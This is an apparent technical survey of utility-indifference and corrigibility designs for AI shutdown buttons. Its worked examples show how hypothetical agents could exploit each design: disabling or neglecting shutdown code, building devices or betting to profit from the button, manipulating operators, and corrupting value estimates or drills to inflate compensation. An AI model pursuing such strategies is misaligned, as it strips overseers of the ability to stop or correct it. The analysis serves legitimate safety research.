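In the 2010 report, Armstrong takes an event X that has outcome 1 with probability p and outcome 0 otherwise. In the story of the guard and the explosives, X is a measurement wired to the detonator, so outcome 1 almost certainly destroys the AI and outcome 0 leaves it running. Armstrong sorts the possible worlds in which X takes place into groups, where two worlds belong to the same group if their histories are identical up to X. Within a group, let U₁ be the average utility of the worlds with X = 1, and U₀ the average for those with X = 0. The new utility function v differs from the original u only after outcome 1:

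v(world) = u(world) − U₁ + U₀ if X = 1

v(world) = u(world) otherwise

Suppose that after some history the AI expects a utility of 10 if X = 0, while the worlds with an explosion are worth 1 or 3 with equal probability. These average 2, so the filter adds 8 to each, making them worth 9 and 11. Their order stays the same, but their average is now 10, so the AI's expected utility no longer depends on how likely the explosion is. Armstrong proves that the AI's decisions before X are the same for every value of p.

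An earlier version compared all the worlds with X = 1 to all those with X = 0, until Nick Bostrom pointed out that new information would break the indifference. Suppose there are four equally likely worlds. The two with X = 0 are worth 2 and 0, and the two with X = 1 are both worth 0. The earlier version raises the last two to 1, the average of the first two. If the AI then learns something that rules out the second and fourth worlds, the remaining worlds are worth 2 and 1, so it wants X to be 0. Grouping by history pairs the first world with the third and raises the third to 2, so the AI is still indifferent to X after learning this.

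An AI that can't yet tell two histories apart can use the average over both and refine it later. Armstrong proves that refining it never makes the earlier calculation wrong, as long as X is independent of everything before it. Operators who understand only a crude version of the utility function can use the same result as a check, since the two outcomes should still have equal value.

Armstrong prefers a quantum measurement for X because its probability stays fixed, though he would also accept a coin toss in a chaotic environment. If X depended on the future value of the stock market, the AI could study the market and change its estimate. It might also work out beforehand that X will certainly be 1. U₀ would then be an average over impossible worlds, which means dividing zero by zero, and the program might fail.

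A quantum measurement is an unriggable event. Armstrong and O'Rourke represent an event by an indicator, a number from 0 to 1 that gives the probability that the event happened in a complete history. The event is unriggable if, whatever the history so far, the indicator's expected value is the same under all policies. An agent may still learn about an unriggable event. In their concert example, the robot can find out a visitor's age by asking for identification, but it can't change the visitor's age. Whether the visitor has a wristband is riggable, because the robot hands out the wristbands.

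### A signal that sometimes fails

Fallenstein added the random event to the three-step model. A press sends a signal that nearly always gets through, and the agent switches to shutdown utility only if it does. The compensation term becomes

f(a₁) = E[U_N | press, signal fails; a₁] − E[U_S | press, signal gets through; a₁]

The bonus is now the normal utility the agent would get if somebody pressed the button and nothing happened. If the signal does get through, the penalty cancels the expected shutdown utility and leaves only this bonus. The expected utility of a first action is therefore

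P(no press) × E[U_N | no press] + P(press) × E[U_N | press, signal fails]

with every term depending on a₁. Suppose the probability of a press is 0.4 and the signal gets through 999 times in 1,000. The agent then chooses its first action as though it believed the probabilities in the last column.

| Case | Real probability | Probability the agent acts on |
|---|---|---|
| No press | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Press, signal fails | 0.0004 | 0.4 |
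| Press, signal gets through | 0.3996 | 0 |

This agent assigns the correct probability to a button press but acts as though the signal will always fail, whereas the 2015 agent acts as though nobody will press the button.

That is enough to defeat the arm that presses the button when a coin lands tails. After tails and a failed signal, the agent has still lost the toss and its normal utility is 0, so the arm scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as watching the toss. The lottery ticket with its device scores 0.001 × 105 + 0.999 × 5 = 5.1, compared with 10 for the agent's ordinary work. Fallenstein could not find a way to make the trick work again when the signal is independent of everything else, but was unsure whether this could be proved impossible. The proof is short if normal utility doesn't depend on the signal either, because presses with a failed signal are then a fair sample of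 all presses, and the agent scores each plan at its true expected normal utility.

In a comment on *Double indifference is better indifference*, a post in which Armstrong extends his method, a reader tried to make the trick work again by using a subagent. The agent builds the subagent and goes to sleep. The subagent receives between 1 and 10 units of material, with each amount equally likely, and can turn each unit into a paperclip. It can also press a button that changes the agent's goal from paperclips to staples. If the subagent never presses the button, it makes 5.5 paperclips on average. If it presses whenever it receives 5 units or fewer, it makes an average of 8 paperclips in the cases where it doesn't press, and the commenter valued the whole plan at 8.

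Armstrong replied that the bonus comes from cases where the subagent presses the button and the goal change fails. The subagent has 3 units on average in those cases, so the plan is worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 3 = 5.5, and pressing gains nothing. The commenter accepted the correction.

The trick works again if the agent can influence the signal. Suppose the agent makes sure somebody presses the button, and builds a device that blocks the signal if its ticket wins and guarantees the signal if the ticket loses. This plan scores 105.

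A more reliable signal makes the design more sensitive to such influence. Suppose the agent can arrange only a one-in-1,000 chance of blocking the signal after a win. If the signal also fails by itself once in 1,000 times, nearly all failures follow losing tickets, and the plan scores 5.2. If it fails by itself once in a billion times, nearly all failures follow a win, and the plan scores 104.9. Operators want a signal that almost never fails, but they must then exclude even very small influences on it. This favours Armstrong's choice of a quantum measurement, provided the formula refers to the measurement itself and not to the signal's arrival, which the agent could prevent by cutting a wire.

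Unlike the 2015 score, this one also includes the probability of a press, so the agent is indifferent to a press only if a press with a failed signal leaves its normal utility unchanged. Suppose the probability of a press is 0.4, and the operators would respond to a failed signal by cutting the power, which lowers normal utility from 10 to 4. Leaving the button alone then scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6, and disabling it scores 9. The agent therefore disables the button, even though the power cut would follow only one press in 1,000. To avoid this, the operators would have to let the agent carry on after a failed signal, when they have already decided to stop it.

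### The bet on the signal

Independence doesn't prevent the agent from making its own wealth depend on the signal. Suppose somebody is certain to press the button. The agent offers a businessperson 100 units if the signal gets through, in return for 1,000 if it fails. The true expectation is

0.001 × 1000 − 0.999 × 100 = −98.9

The agent's score counts only the futures in which the signal fails. The agent wins the bet in all of them, so it values the bet at +1,000, and would do so even if it had to pay a million when the signal got through. In Fallenstein's version, the signal has a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of failing, and the agent bets everything it owns on that failure against ten times as much. The businessperson accepts, and the agent loses all its money.

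The compensation term makes up for the agent's loss, as it does with the side bets on the press. Leaving a fraction of shutdown utility uncancelled, as in the ε modification, is a weak remedy. Even if the programmers left all of it uncancelled and the agent counted the 100 units in full, the bet would still score 1000 − 99.9 = 900.1.

The bet also gives the agent a reason to get the button pressed. If nobody presses it, the agent gives the signal its correct probability and sees the bet as a loss. Suppose the bet is settled by a test of the signal even when there is no press:

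| Chance of a press | True value of the bet | Agent's score for the bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −98.9 | −98.9 |
| 0.4 | −98.9 | 340.7 |
| 1 | −98.9 | 1,000 |

At a press probability of 0.4, the agent would give up to 659 units of normal utility to make a press certain. Desideratum 3 forbids this incentive, which leads Fallenstein's agent to promise the businessperson that it will have the button pressed.

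The customer can also still buy insurance from the agent. If the contract earns the agent 1 for no press and makes it pay 100 for any press, the agent now correctly values it at −39.4 and refuses. But the customer is worried about losing the agent's services, which happens only if the signal gets through. The agent values a contract that pays out only in that case at +1, so it accepts.

*Forum digest: corrigibility, utility indifference and related control ideas* (2015) reports that Fallenstein concluded that Armstrong's approach avoids the exact problem in the 2015 paper but still shifts the agent's probabilities, which leads to foolish results. In the discussion that includes the subagent example, a participant notes that the agent will bet at any odds against ever changing its goal.

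### Why a constant reward has the same effect

The betting doesn't depend on the details of the compensation formula. A constant reward c for an unriggable event Z is enough to make an agent act as though Z were impossible (Armstrong and O'Rourke, Theorem 13).

Let Z be the signal getting through after a certain press, and let the agent's ordinary work be worth 10. The constant-reward agent values its options at

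without the bet: 0.999 × c + 0.001 × 10 = 0.999c + 0.01

with the bet: 0.999 × c + 0.001 × 1010 = 0.999c + 1.01

The bet is worth 1 more than the alternative, whatever c is. An agent that believed the signal always failed would value the alternative at 10 and the bet at 1,010. The original agent's value for each option is 0.001 times this agent's value, plus a constant that no policy can change, so both agents must rank the options the same way.

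The two agents agree because neither counts the 100 units it pays when the signal gets through. If an agent's utility is designed not to depend on anything that happens after a successful shutdown, the agent will also be indifferent to losing bets in that case.

The disbelief is useful for some purposes. The 2015 digest describes Armstrong's proposal to give an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, a small random chance of producing no output. The oracle predicts what would happen if it produced none, so it can't make its prediction come true by announcing it. An oracle also has little to bet with, unlike an agent that runs a building site and can sign contracts.

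### Does the agent keep its shutdown mechanism?

The random event gives the agent no reason to maintain its shutdown mechanism. Fallenstein's score counts normal utility when the button isn't pressed and when it is pressed but the signal fails, but it never counts shutdown utility. On the construction site, the careless build scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 10 = 10, and the careful build scores 9.99. The agent therefore leaves out the halting code again, because it would need that code only if the signal got through.

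The 2010 formula has no separate shutdown utility, but it subtracts U₁, the average utility after outcome 1. Before X, the AI therefore ranks its plans by what happens after outcome 0. If it could gain 0.01 by using the guard's explosives to dig foundations, it would use them. Humans own and maintain the explosives in Armstrong's story, so neglect alone would not disarm them. But a subagent the AI has built elsewhere would survive the explosion, and the AI has no reason to give humans a way to stop it.

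Arbital's *Utility indifference* reaches the same conclusion about the 2010 report, but it misstates the report's formula. Arbital's version leaves out the random event and compares the best achievable values of two utility functions, whereas Armstrong compares averages of a single utility function. The objection depends only on the minus sign, which both formulas have, so Arbital's conclusion also applies to the random-event version.

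Armstrong expected a self-improving AI to keep the filter unless it had a special reason to drop it, such as another agent threatening to blow up AIs that use it. But he warned that the AI might raise the utility of defecting in worlds where X never takes place, which the filter does not affect. In a later proposal, summarised in the 2015 digest, pressing the button only permits the agent to change its own utility function, and a small extra term rewards the change, which gives the agent some reason to remain able to change. Armstrong argued that the agent would also manipulate its operators into pressing the button, but only if doing so took extremely little effort.

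### Double indifference

Even if the event cannot be rigged, the payment depends on the agent's own expectations. An agent that knows its goal will change can profit by altering the part of itself that calculates those expectations, to raise the bonus and lower the penalty. In *Double indifference is better indifference*, Armstrong proposes a second compensation to remove this incentive.

*Example of double indifference* illustrates the problem with a coin toss. The agent's current goal gives 1 for heads and 0 for tails, but will soon be replaced by a goal that gives the reverse. The agent believes the coin is fair, so the bonus and the penalty are both 0.5 and the payment is 0. Before the change, the agent can adopt a new estimator that assigns probability 1 to heads. The bonus is then 1 and the penalty is 0, so the payment is 1. Under its current belief that the coin is fair, the agent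 expects 0.5 if it keeps its estimator and 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 if it corrupts the estimator.

The agent can gain from corrupting its estimator even if it then makes worse decisions, because the payment can outweigh the loss. Suppose it will later be able to pay 0.1 for a bet that returns 0.4 on tails. With its present estimator, it would accept the bet and gain 0.1 on average, for an expected total of 0.6. With the corrupted one, it would decline the bet and still expect 1.5.

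The second compensation applies when the agent changes its estimator. It replaces the payments the new estimator will calculate with those the current one would calculate. Corrupting the estimator is then worth 0.5 and keeping it is worth 0.6, so the agent protects it. The agent can still improve its estimator. With one that predicted the toss perfectly, it would accept the bet only when the coin was going to land tails. That is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65, so the agent would adopt it. Armstrong doesn't compensate for every effect of the change because that would also make the agent indifferent to accuracy.

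The agent has another loophole if it can change its estimator more than once. It can adopt the corrupted estimator early, knowing that it will switch back before any decision depends on it, and collect the second compensation when it does. Armstrong closes this loophole by making each second compensation also cancel all later ones. Each payment is defined using only later payments, so the definition isn't circular, but the sums may not converge if the agent can make unlimited changes.

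Ordinary indifference is enough if the estimators are sequentially unbiased, meaning that the agent's present estimate always equals the average of the estimates it expects to make later. An agent that changes its expectations only in response to evidence meets this condition.

The second compensation also does not stop the bet on the signal. The agent gains from that bet even if its estimates are perfectly accurate, because the bonus in the payment is based on the futures in which the signal fails. The commenter who gave the subagent example had suggested calculating the value of "no press" as the result of an intervention on the button, instead of as a conditional expectation.

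## What changes when "no shutdown" is defined differently?

With the 2015 compensatory reward, the agent plans for the futures in which nobody presses the button. With Fallenstein's, it plans as though the signal will fail after any press. Designers can define "no shutdown" in other ways, and each definition changes what the agent can exploit.

### Holding the button up

One alternative is to define "no shutdown" as a causal intervention. In a causal model, each variable has a formula that gives its value from its causes. An intervention, written do(), replaces a variable's formula with a constant, leaves the variable's causes unchanged, and recalculates its effects. For example, turning a barometer's needle to a low reading by hand is not evidence of a storm, although a low reading normally is.

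To intervene on the shutdown button, the designer imagines that something holds it up. The coin, the arm and the operators' intentions stay as they were, and only the effects of the button change. The bonus for a press is then the normal utility the agent would have earned in that same future if the button had stayed up. In futures where no press was coming, holding the button up makes no difference. The agent's total score is therefore

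P(no press) × E[U_N | no press] + P(press) × E[U_N if held up | press] = E[U_N | do(no press)]

with every term depending on the first action, a₁.

Consider again the agent that can build an arm to press the button when a coin lands tails. By the score that Soares and colleagues use, the arm raises the agent's expectation from 5 to 10, because an unpressed button implies heads. Under the intervention, the coin still lands tails half the time. The arm pushes, the button doesn't move, and the agent is left with a normal utility of 0. If the arm costs c, the plan scores

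0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 − c = 5 − c

so the agent doesn't build it.

The intervention also removes the agent's motive for provoking the operators. Programming a crane to swing over a footpath if a coin lands tails scored 8.6 when the agent ignored most of the damage. It now scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−5) = 2.5, because the agent counts the damage whether or not the operators react. The agent also gains nothing by persuading operators to ignore a plan whose success would alarm them, because its score already includes every success, even those after which they would have pressed the button.

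In *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning*, Armstrong objected that causal counterfactuals allow infinite improbability drives. A commenter replied that the problem affects the evidential version, which conditions on the button instead of intervening on it, and Armstrong withdrew the objection.

### What the intervention leaves in place

Shutdown utility still cancels out of the score. In the construction site example, with the button held up, the careless build is worth 10 and the careful build is worth 9.99, so the agent again leaves out the halting code.

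The agent also still takes side bets on the button. It plans for a world where the button never goes down, so it accepts the customer's insurance contract. But the contract's wording now matters. If the agent must pay whenever the operators push the button, whether or not the button moves, the intervention leaves the chance of a payout at 0.4, so the agent values the contract correctly and refuses it.

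The agent will also bet that pushing the button has no effect. Suppose it wins 10 if the operators push and the button stays up, and loses 100 if they push and the button goes down. With a reliable button and a push probability of 0.4, the bet has an expected value of −40, but the agent scores it at +4. Once it has made the bet, it has a reason to provoke a push, because making the push certain would raise the score to +10.

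*Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* explains this behaviour with a three-sided die. One side, which comes up with a tiny probability ε, activates a hidden mechanism that holds the button up. Another, equally unlikely, activates one that pushes it down. On the third side, which comes up almost every time, the button responds normally. The agent can see the button but not the die, and its utility function is

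U = q × U_N if the mechanism holds the button up

U = (1 − q) × U_S if the mechanism pushes it down

U = 0 otherwise

When q is close to 1, this is a variant of utility indifference. The agent has no reason to press or guard the button, because physical force makes no difference in either of the cases it cares about. But these are also the cases where the button's position is unrelated to what the operators want, so the agent accepts bets that make sense only if the two are always unrelated.

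In the second problem, which the post credits to Yudkowsky, operators push the button, see that nothing happens, and turn to other means such as bombs. As with the power cut after a failed signal, the agent plans for this even though it hardly ever happens. With the same figures, it would give up as much as 2.4 units to make sure the operators never resort to bombs, perhaps by manipulating them psychologically. Operators could promise not to use other means if the button fails, but the post calls this brittle and unrealistic.

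Designers could intervene on the operators' decision instead of on the button, so that nobody pushes the button in the imagined world. This might remove the motive to prevent bombing, but the agent would then plan for operators who don't ask it to stop even when they see a crane swing over a footpath, and its plans might depend on them tolerating such risks.

### Counting both positions of the button

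A designer can restore the incentive to maintain the shutdown mechanism by including a world in which the button is down. Carey and Everitt call this causal indifference and credit it to Taylor (2016). Their version intervenes on the human's request, and the agent chooses the policy that maximises

E[U_N | do(no request)] + E[U_S | do(request)]

The formula includes no payment. The agent can't gain by making a shutdown request more or less likely, because the formula sets whether the request occurs in both terms and doesn't subtract shutdown utility, which therefore isn't cancelled.

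On the construction site, the careful build scores 9.99 + 2 = 11.99 and the careless one 10 − 1000 = −990, so the agent writes the halting code. If it can also check the code, for the same utility penalty as before, it runs nine checks, however likely the operators are to press the button. An agent with the ε modification would neglect a button meant for rare emergencies, but this agent maintains such a button as carefully as one used daily.

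Adding 100 to every value of U_S raises every policy's score by 100, so the agent behaves the same way. Multiplying U_S by 100 does change its behaviour, so designers still have to decide how much normal utility a better shutdown is worth.

Carey and Everitt prove a stronger guarantee for this method than for utility indifference. In their Proposition 17, the shutdown utility is −k if the agent fails to shut down and 0 otherwise. The proposition assumes that some policy is obedient and that the best policies keep the human vigilant and are cautious once k is large enough. A suitable k then makes the agent obey even requests that the human would not make. Unlike utility indifference, this method only needs at least one first action to preserve the ability to shut down, because the agent has a reason to choose it.

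Keeping the human vigilant remains an assumption, and it fails for this agent too in Carey and Everitt's example of the manipulated human.

The agent also bets at the wrong odds. The two terms have equal weight, so the agent acts as though the chance of a shutdown request were one half. If the real chance is 0.9, a bet that wins 3 without a request and loses 2 with a request is worth 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 2 = −1.5, but the agent scores it at 3 − 2 = +1. This score assumes that U_S includes the money. Carey and Everitt's U_S doesn't, so the agent will insure the customer for any sum.

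*Two problems* describes what such an agent does before it learns the button's position. With q at one half, the agent acquires resources and postpones important decisions, because it will soon know which utility function to pursue. It stays patient as long as it expects to learn the button's position soon, but operators would still have to watch it accumulate resources for a purpose it doesn't yet know.

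### Stable actions

Olah and Taylor's rule requires an action to be the best one given the probability of a button press that the action produces. In the evidential form, where the agent conditions on the button, such an action may not exist. Arbital's *Utility indifference* argues this with an asteroid case.

The form that Olah and Taylor actually proposed, in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, intervenes on the button. A commitment to press if the asteroid hits then leaves the chance of a hit unchanged, so the agent has no reason to make one. The rule also allows the agent to choose at random. Let d be the probabilities with which it chooses its actions, and d′ any alternative. The alternative's score is

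v_d(d′) = average utility when d determines the button's position and d′ determines the action

The choice d is stable if no alternative scores higher than d. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a stable d exists, although it may be a random mix of actions rather than a single action.

The post illustrates this with four actions. The table lists each action's utility with the button held in one position, regardless of what the action would actually have done to the button.

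| Action | Real position of the button | Utility if held up | Utility if held down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | up | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | down | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips, which provokes a press | down | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button and make 9 paperclips | up | 9 | 0 |

No single action is stable. An agent that shuts down at once leaves the button up, and with the button up it should have made 10 paperclips. But if it makes 10 paperclips, the button is pressed, and it should have shut down. The stable choice is to take each of these two actions half the time. The button is then down half the time, both actions score 5, and the other two actions score less.

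This solution leaves the button alone but performs very poorly. The agent shuts down only when nobody presses the button and makes paperclips only when somebody does, so its actual utility is always 0. Its score of 5 comes entirely from combinations of action and button state that never occur. Destroying the button would actually have earned 9. Arbital describes a suspected fault of this kind in the causal form, because an agent that ignores the true correlation between the button and everything else may assign little or no probability to the actual world.

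The rule keeps the agent from destroying the button only if doing so would mean making fewer paperclips. If destroying the button let the agent make 11 paperclips instead of 9, destroying it would be a stable action, because the button would be up and no other action would earn more with it up.

In a longer version of the game, the agent has ten steps, and the human presses the button after the eighth paperclip. Utility is the number of paperclips if nobody presses the button, and the number of steps spent switched off if somebody does. One commenter tentatively calculated that the agent would shut down immediately with probability 4/9 and otherwise make paperclips until the press. This policy scores 50/9, or about 5.6, but its real expected utility is 10/9, or about 1.1.

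An agent following the rule also ignores signs that a press is coming. In an example from the comments on Olah and Taylor's post, a fair coin is flipped, the agent makes a paperclip or a staple, and then somebody presses the button if and only if the coin landed heads. A paperclip is worth 3 if there is a press, and a staple is worth 2 if there isn't. An agent that looked at the coin could earn 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.5 on average. But under the intervention the coin provides no evidence about the button, so the agent always makes paperclips and earns 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 on average.

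Commenters disagreed about whether this is a fault. One thought it was the intended result, because the coin matters only through its effect on the button, and the agent is supposed to ignore that effect. The commenter who gave the example wanted an agent that would notice preparations for a shutdown and limit the damage early, without trying to influence whether the button is pressed. An operator would probably want this too, just as a crane driver who sees a colleague running toward the stop button should not start another lift.

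### What would have happened under a default policy

The probability of a press can also come from a policy that the agent isn't following. *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* proposes using a separate, fixed distribution over actions. In the comments, Taylor objected that the result would have little to do with the agent's real situation. If those actions are random, humans might never press the button in response. The agent would then be confident that no press was coming and wouldn't use any resources to check the button. A later commenter noted that the proposal also allows improbability drives because it conditions on the button.

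Armstrong and O'Rourke give the idea a precise form, which they call the policy counterfactual. They start with an event X that the agent can influence and a default policy π₀. They then define a new event Y, which is that X would have happened if the agent had followed π₀ from the start. The probability of Y after a history h is

P(Y | h) = Σ P(initial state s | h) × P(X | s, π₀)

The history matters only as evidence about the world's initial state. The agent's real policy doesn't appear in the second factor and can't change the initial state, so Y is unriggable (their Theorem 7). The agent receives a mix of two reward functions, weighted by the probabilities of Y and not-Y.

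In Armstrong and O'Rourke's concert example, X means that a visitor has a wristband. They choose always asking for identification as the default policy. This policy is bad, with an average reward of −1, but under it a visitor gets a wristband exactly when he or she is old enough to drink. Y therefore means that the visitor is old enough, and at the bar the robot earns 1 for serving an adult and loses 1 for serving a minor.

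| Robot's behaviour | Reward based on the real wristband | Reward based on the default policy |
|---|---|---|
| Wristbands and drinks by appearance | 149/300 | 1/6 |
| Wristbands and drinks for everybody | 99/100 | 0 |
| Asks for identification every time | −1 | −1 |

The robot that serves everybody now earns nothing on average. It gains 0.5 from adults, loses 0.495 by serving minors whom staff haven't caught, and loses 0.005 in penalties. Going by appearance is the best policy (Proposition 9).

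But the wristband no longer controls who gets a drink. If a manager removes the wristband from an adult who is already drunk, the robot keeps serving that adult, who would still have received a wristband under the default policy. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that this approach is unsuitable if humans want to use X to control the agent in the actual world.

The loss is more serious with a shutdown button. Suppose X is a button press and the default policy is to stand idle. Operators would press the button on an idle machine perhaps once in a thousand times, so the agent gives its normal utility a weight of 0.999 and its shutdown utility a weight of 0.001. If it then starts digging toward a gas main and somebody presses the button, those weights hardly change, because the press affects them only as evidence that the operators would have stopped an idle machine too. The agent therefore has almost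 no reason to obey the button, and so no reason to interfere with it.

Nor would a default policy help to set the size of a payment. Its value doesn't depend on what the agent does, so the payment would again be fixed. If standing idle were worth 6, a press would always be worth 6. In the running example, where carrying on is worth 10 and the chance of a press is 0.4, the agent would score 8.4 by ignoring the button and 9 by disabling it.

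### Letting a rare check stand in for the event

Armstrong and O'Rourke offer a second construction, the causal counterfactual, to return control to the humans. It uses two unriggable events as stand-ins, one for X happening and one for X not happening. Whatever the agent does, each stand-in can be no more likely than the event it represents, so once X is certain, the stand-in for X not happening is impossible. Each stand-in must also be independent of the reward attached to it, and at least one must still be possible after every history. The agent receives reward only when one of the stand-ins happens.

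At the concert, staff check one visitor in a hundred. The event "staff check the visitor and find an adult" stands in for "has a wristband", and "staff check the visitor and find a minor" stands in for "has no wristband". The robot can't affect either event at the door, so it doesn't gain by handing out extra wristbands. It scores 1/200 − 1/300 = 1/600 per visitor if it judges by appearance, and 1/200 − 1/200 = 0 if it gives everybody a wristband.

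At the bar, the robot sees a wristband but often doesn't know whether staff checked the visitor. If they did, the visitor must be an adult, because staff would have removed a minor's wristband. Serving can therefore gain reward but not lose it, though a gain is unlikely. After the robot gives a wristband to somebody who looks old enough and sees no correction, it expects to gain 2/299 by serving that person. It serves anybody with a wristband, so the wristband does control whether the robot serves. In general, once the history shows whether X happened, the agent pursues the reward that the designers attached to that outcome (Theorem 11).

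The three-sided die in *Two problems* has much the same structure. The hidden mechanisms are unriggable, and each can operate only if the button ends up in the corresponding position. An agent that sees the button down knows that nothing held it up, so it pursues shutdown utility.

But when operators respond to a jammed button with bombs, a mechanism that holds the button up also changes how much normal utility the agent can earn. This violates the independence condition and gives the agent its motive to prevent the bombing. Agents can have a motive to make side bets even without this violation, so the robot at the concert would still bet that staff will check the next visitor.

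### The moment from which the loss counts

After designers choose which world to imagine, they still have to decide when to start measuring the agent's loss. In Carey's example, measurement starts once the system has reached the state in which operators can stop it, which is too late to influence whether it enters that state. If continuing from that state is worth 10 and a route around it is worth 10.01, the system avoids the state, because entering it is worth 10 whether or not the operators stop the system.

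If the payment were calculated before the system chose a route, it would rise to 10.01, the value of avoiding shutdown altogether. If the system is certain that the operators will stop it, the two routes tie, which is the undefined choice that Carey describes. If they will stop it with probability 0.4, entering is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 10.01 = 10.004, less than the detour's 10.01, so the system still takes the detour. A payment of 10.025 would produce a tie, but that figure depends on the probability of shutdown, which the compensation was meant to make irrelevant.

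Calculating the bonus from an earlier moment can also give the agent a reason to build the arm again. Suppose the bonus is 5, the value the agent expected before the coin landed. If the agent builds the arm, it gets 10 on heads without a press. On tails the arm presses the button, and the agent gets 5 instead of 0. The plan is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5, compared with 5 without the arm, so the agent would give up as much as 2.5 units to build it. This happens even if the designer calculates the 5 by holding the button up, because the average covers heads as well as tails. To remove the incentive, the designer must calculate the bonus from the futures in which the press actually follows.

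Starting the calculation too late has the opposite effect. If it starts an hour after the press, when the machines have already stopped, carrying on may be worth nothing. In that case, with a press probability of 0.4, the agent scores 6 by leaving the button alone and 9 by disabling it, so it disables the button. Holtman's virtual continuation starts from the state of the world at the press, after the coin has landed but before the shutdown has had any effect.

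Even this does not prevent Carey's detour, because the detour raises normal utility, so the agent would want it even if the button didn't exist. Causal indifference does prevent it if the shutdown utility includes a penalty for being out of reach. With a penalty of 1 for failing to shut down, the detour scores 10.01 − 1 = 9.01, while entering the state scores 10.

The table compares the definitions. "Neglect" means letting the shutdown mechanism fail, and a "profitable bypass" is any way of avoiding or disabling the button that also raises normal utility.

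| How the design defines "no shutdown" | What it removes | What it leaves or introduces |
|---|---|---|
| Average over futures without a press (2015) | Costly actions that only change the chance of a press | Arms, provoked presses, side bets, neglect, profitable bypasses |
| A press whose signal fails (Fallenstein) | Arms that press after bad luck | Bets on the signal, neglect, profitable bypasses |
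| Button held up by intervention, with full compensation | Arms and provoked presses, unless a bet rewards them | Bets on the button, manipulation of operators who would resist, neglect, profitable bypasses |
| Request set both ways, without compensation (Carey and Everitt) | Arms, neglect, bypasses that gain less than the penalty | Bets at the wrong odds, manipulation that pays when there is no request |
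| Stable action, evidential form | Fixed weights that differ from the real chance of a press | Possibly no action that satisfies the rule |
| Stable action, causal form | Arms | Plans for combinations that never occur, disregard of warnings, profitable bypasses |
| Press under a default policy (Armstrong and O'Rourke) | Any gain from influencing the real press | Loss of human control through the button |
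| Rare check as a stand-in (Armstrong and O'Rourke) | Gain from influencing the event, without loss of human control | Bets on the check, manipulation if the check affects the reward |
| Value counted from the state where shutdown is possible (Carey) | Resistance inside that state | Detours around it for a slight gain |
| Value counted from before the agent's luck is known | Resistance when the agent's prospects have not changed | Arms that insure against bad luck, resistance after good luck |
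| Value counted from the press (Holtman) | Insurance against losses before the press | Neglect unless the designer adds a separate penalty, profitable bypasses |

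## What happens when the payment rests on a learned estimate of value?

Whichever world the designers choose to represent "no shutdown", the payment depends on that world's expected value. The proofs assume this value is known exactly, and Holtman's agents could calculate it because they planned in a small, fully specified factory. An agent trained by reinforcement learning, which means learning from rewards by trial and error, can only estimate it. In many such agents, a part of the neural network called the critic learns to predict future reward, and the payment would have to be based on its predictions.

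### How much error the agent tolerates

In the running example, the correct payment is 8. If the estimate is 9, a press is worth 2 + 9 = 11, compared with 10 for no press. Leaving the button alone is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 11 = 10.4, so the agent would give up as much as 11 − 10.4 = 0.6 to make a press certain. If the estimate is 7, a press is worth only 9, and the agent would give up as much as 0.4 to prevent one.

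If the payment is wrong by an amount e, the expected utility of a first action becomes

E[U; a₁] = v_N(a₁) + p × e

The error makes the agent's calculation depend on p, the probability of a press, which it did not under exact compensation. The table applies the same error to all three actions in the example.

| Error in the payment | Ignore the button | Disable it | Stage the stunt | What the agent does |
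|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 8.8 | 8.997 | 6.8 | disables the button |
| −1 | 9.6 | 8.999 | 8.6 | ignores the button |
| 0 | 10 | 9 | 9.5 | ignores the button |
| +1 | 10.4 | 9.001 | 10.4 | ignores it or stages the stunt |
| +2 | 10.8 | 9.002 | 11.3 | stages the stunt |

This agent leaves the button alone if the payment is too low by no more than about 2.5 or too high by less than 1. As with a fixed payment, the margin depends on how much utility the agent loses by manipulating the button. If the stunt lowered normal utility by 0.05 instead of 0.5, an overestimate of just over 0.1 would be enough to make the agent perform it.

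Errors that differ from plan to plan are worse, because a maximiser picks the plans whose payment the critic overestimates. If the errors for a thousand plans are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the largest will typically be a little over 3. At a press probability of 0.4, the plan with that error looks about 1.3 better than it is.

An error in the estimate does no harm if the agent uses the same estimate for both the payment and its decisions. Armstrong's general formula for the payment uses the agent's own valuation. An agent that wrongly values carrying on at 11 will calculate a payment of 9, but it also expects 11 if nobody presses the button, so it remains indifferent. The problem arises when the payment and the agent's decisions rest on different estimates. This can easily happen in training, where the agent learns from the rewards it actually receives.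 After enough presses, it will have learned that a press brings 11 and no press brings 10.

### Influencing the estimate

An agent that can change the estimate can increase its own compensatory reward. Armstrong's posts on double indifference show this for an agent that rewrites its own estimator, but a learning agent could get the same result by changing the data it learns from.

Suppose the programmers estimate shutdown utility from ten drills that don't count towards the agent's own score. In five of them the agent leaves some machines running, so its shutdown utility is 0 instead of 2. The estimate of v_S falls from 2 to 1, and the payment rises from 8 to 9. At the next real press, the agent shuts down properly and receives 2 + 9 = 11 instead of 10. It could also inflate the payment in other ways, for instance by taking on only easy work while the critic is learning the value of continuing.

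Counting the drills removes most of the profit. If the estimate averages the last ten presses, drills included, one botched shutdown loses the agent 2 but adds 0.2 to each of the next ten payments, so the agent breaks even. It would still gain if a drill counted for less than a real press.

The argument so far is theoretical. *Corrigibility Transformation*, discussed below, also treats manipulation of the estimate as a theoretical risk, and its experiments do not test for it. No one seems to have published an observation of a trained agent raising a shutdown payment in this way, but the lack of observations is weak evidence about what such an agent would do.

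### Learners that need no payment

Some learning algorithms ignore interruptions even without payment. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), consider a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse or carry boxes in from outside, which is more important and earns a larger reward. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human shuts the robot down and carries it indoors. The robot may learn to stay inside, although nobody intended the shutdowns as feedback on the job.

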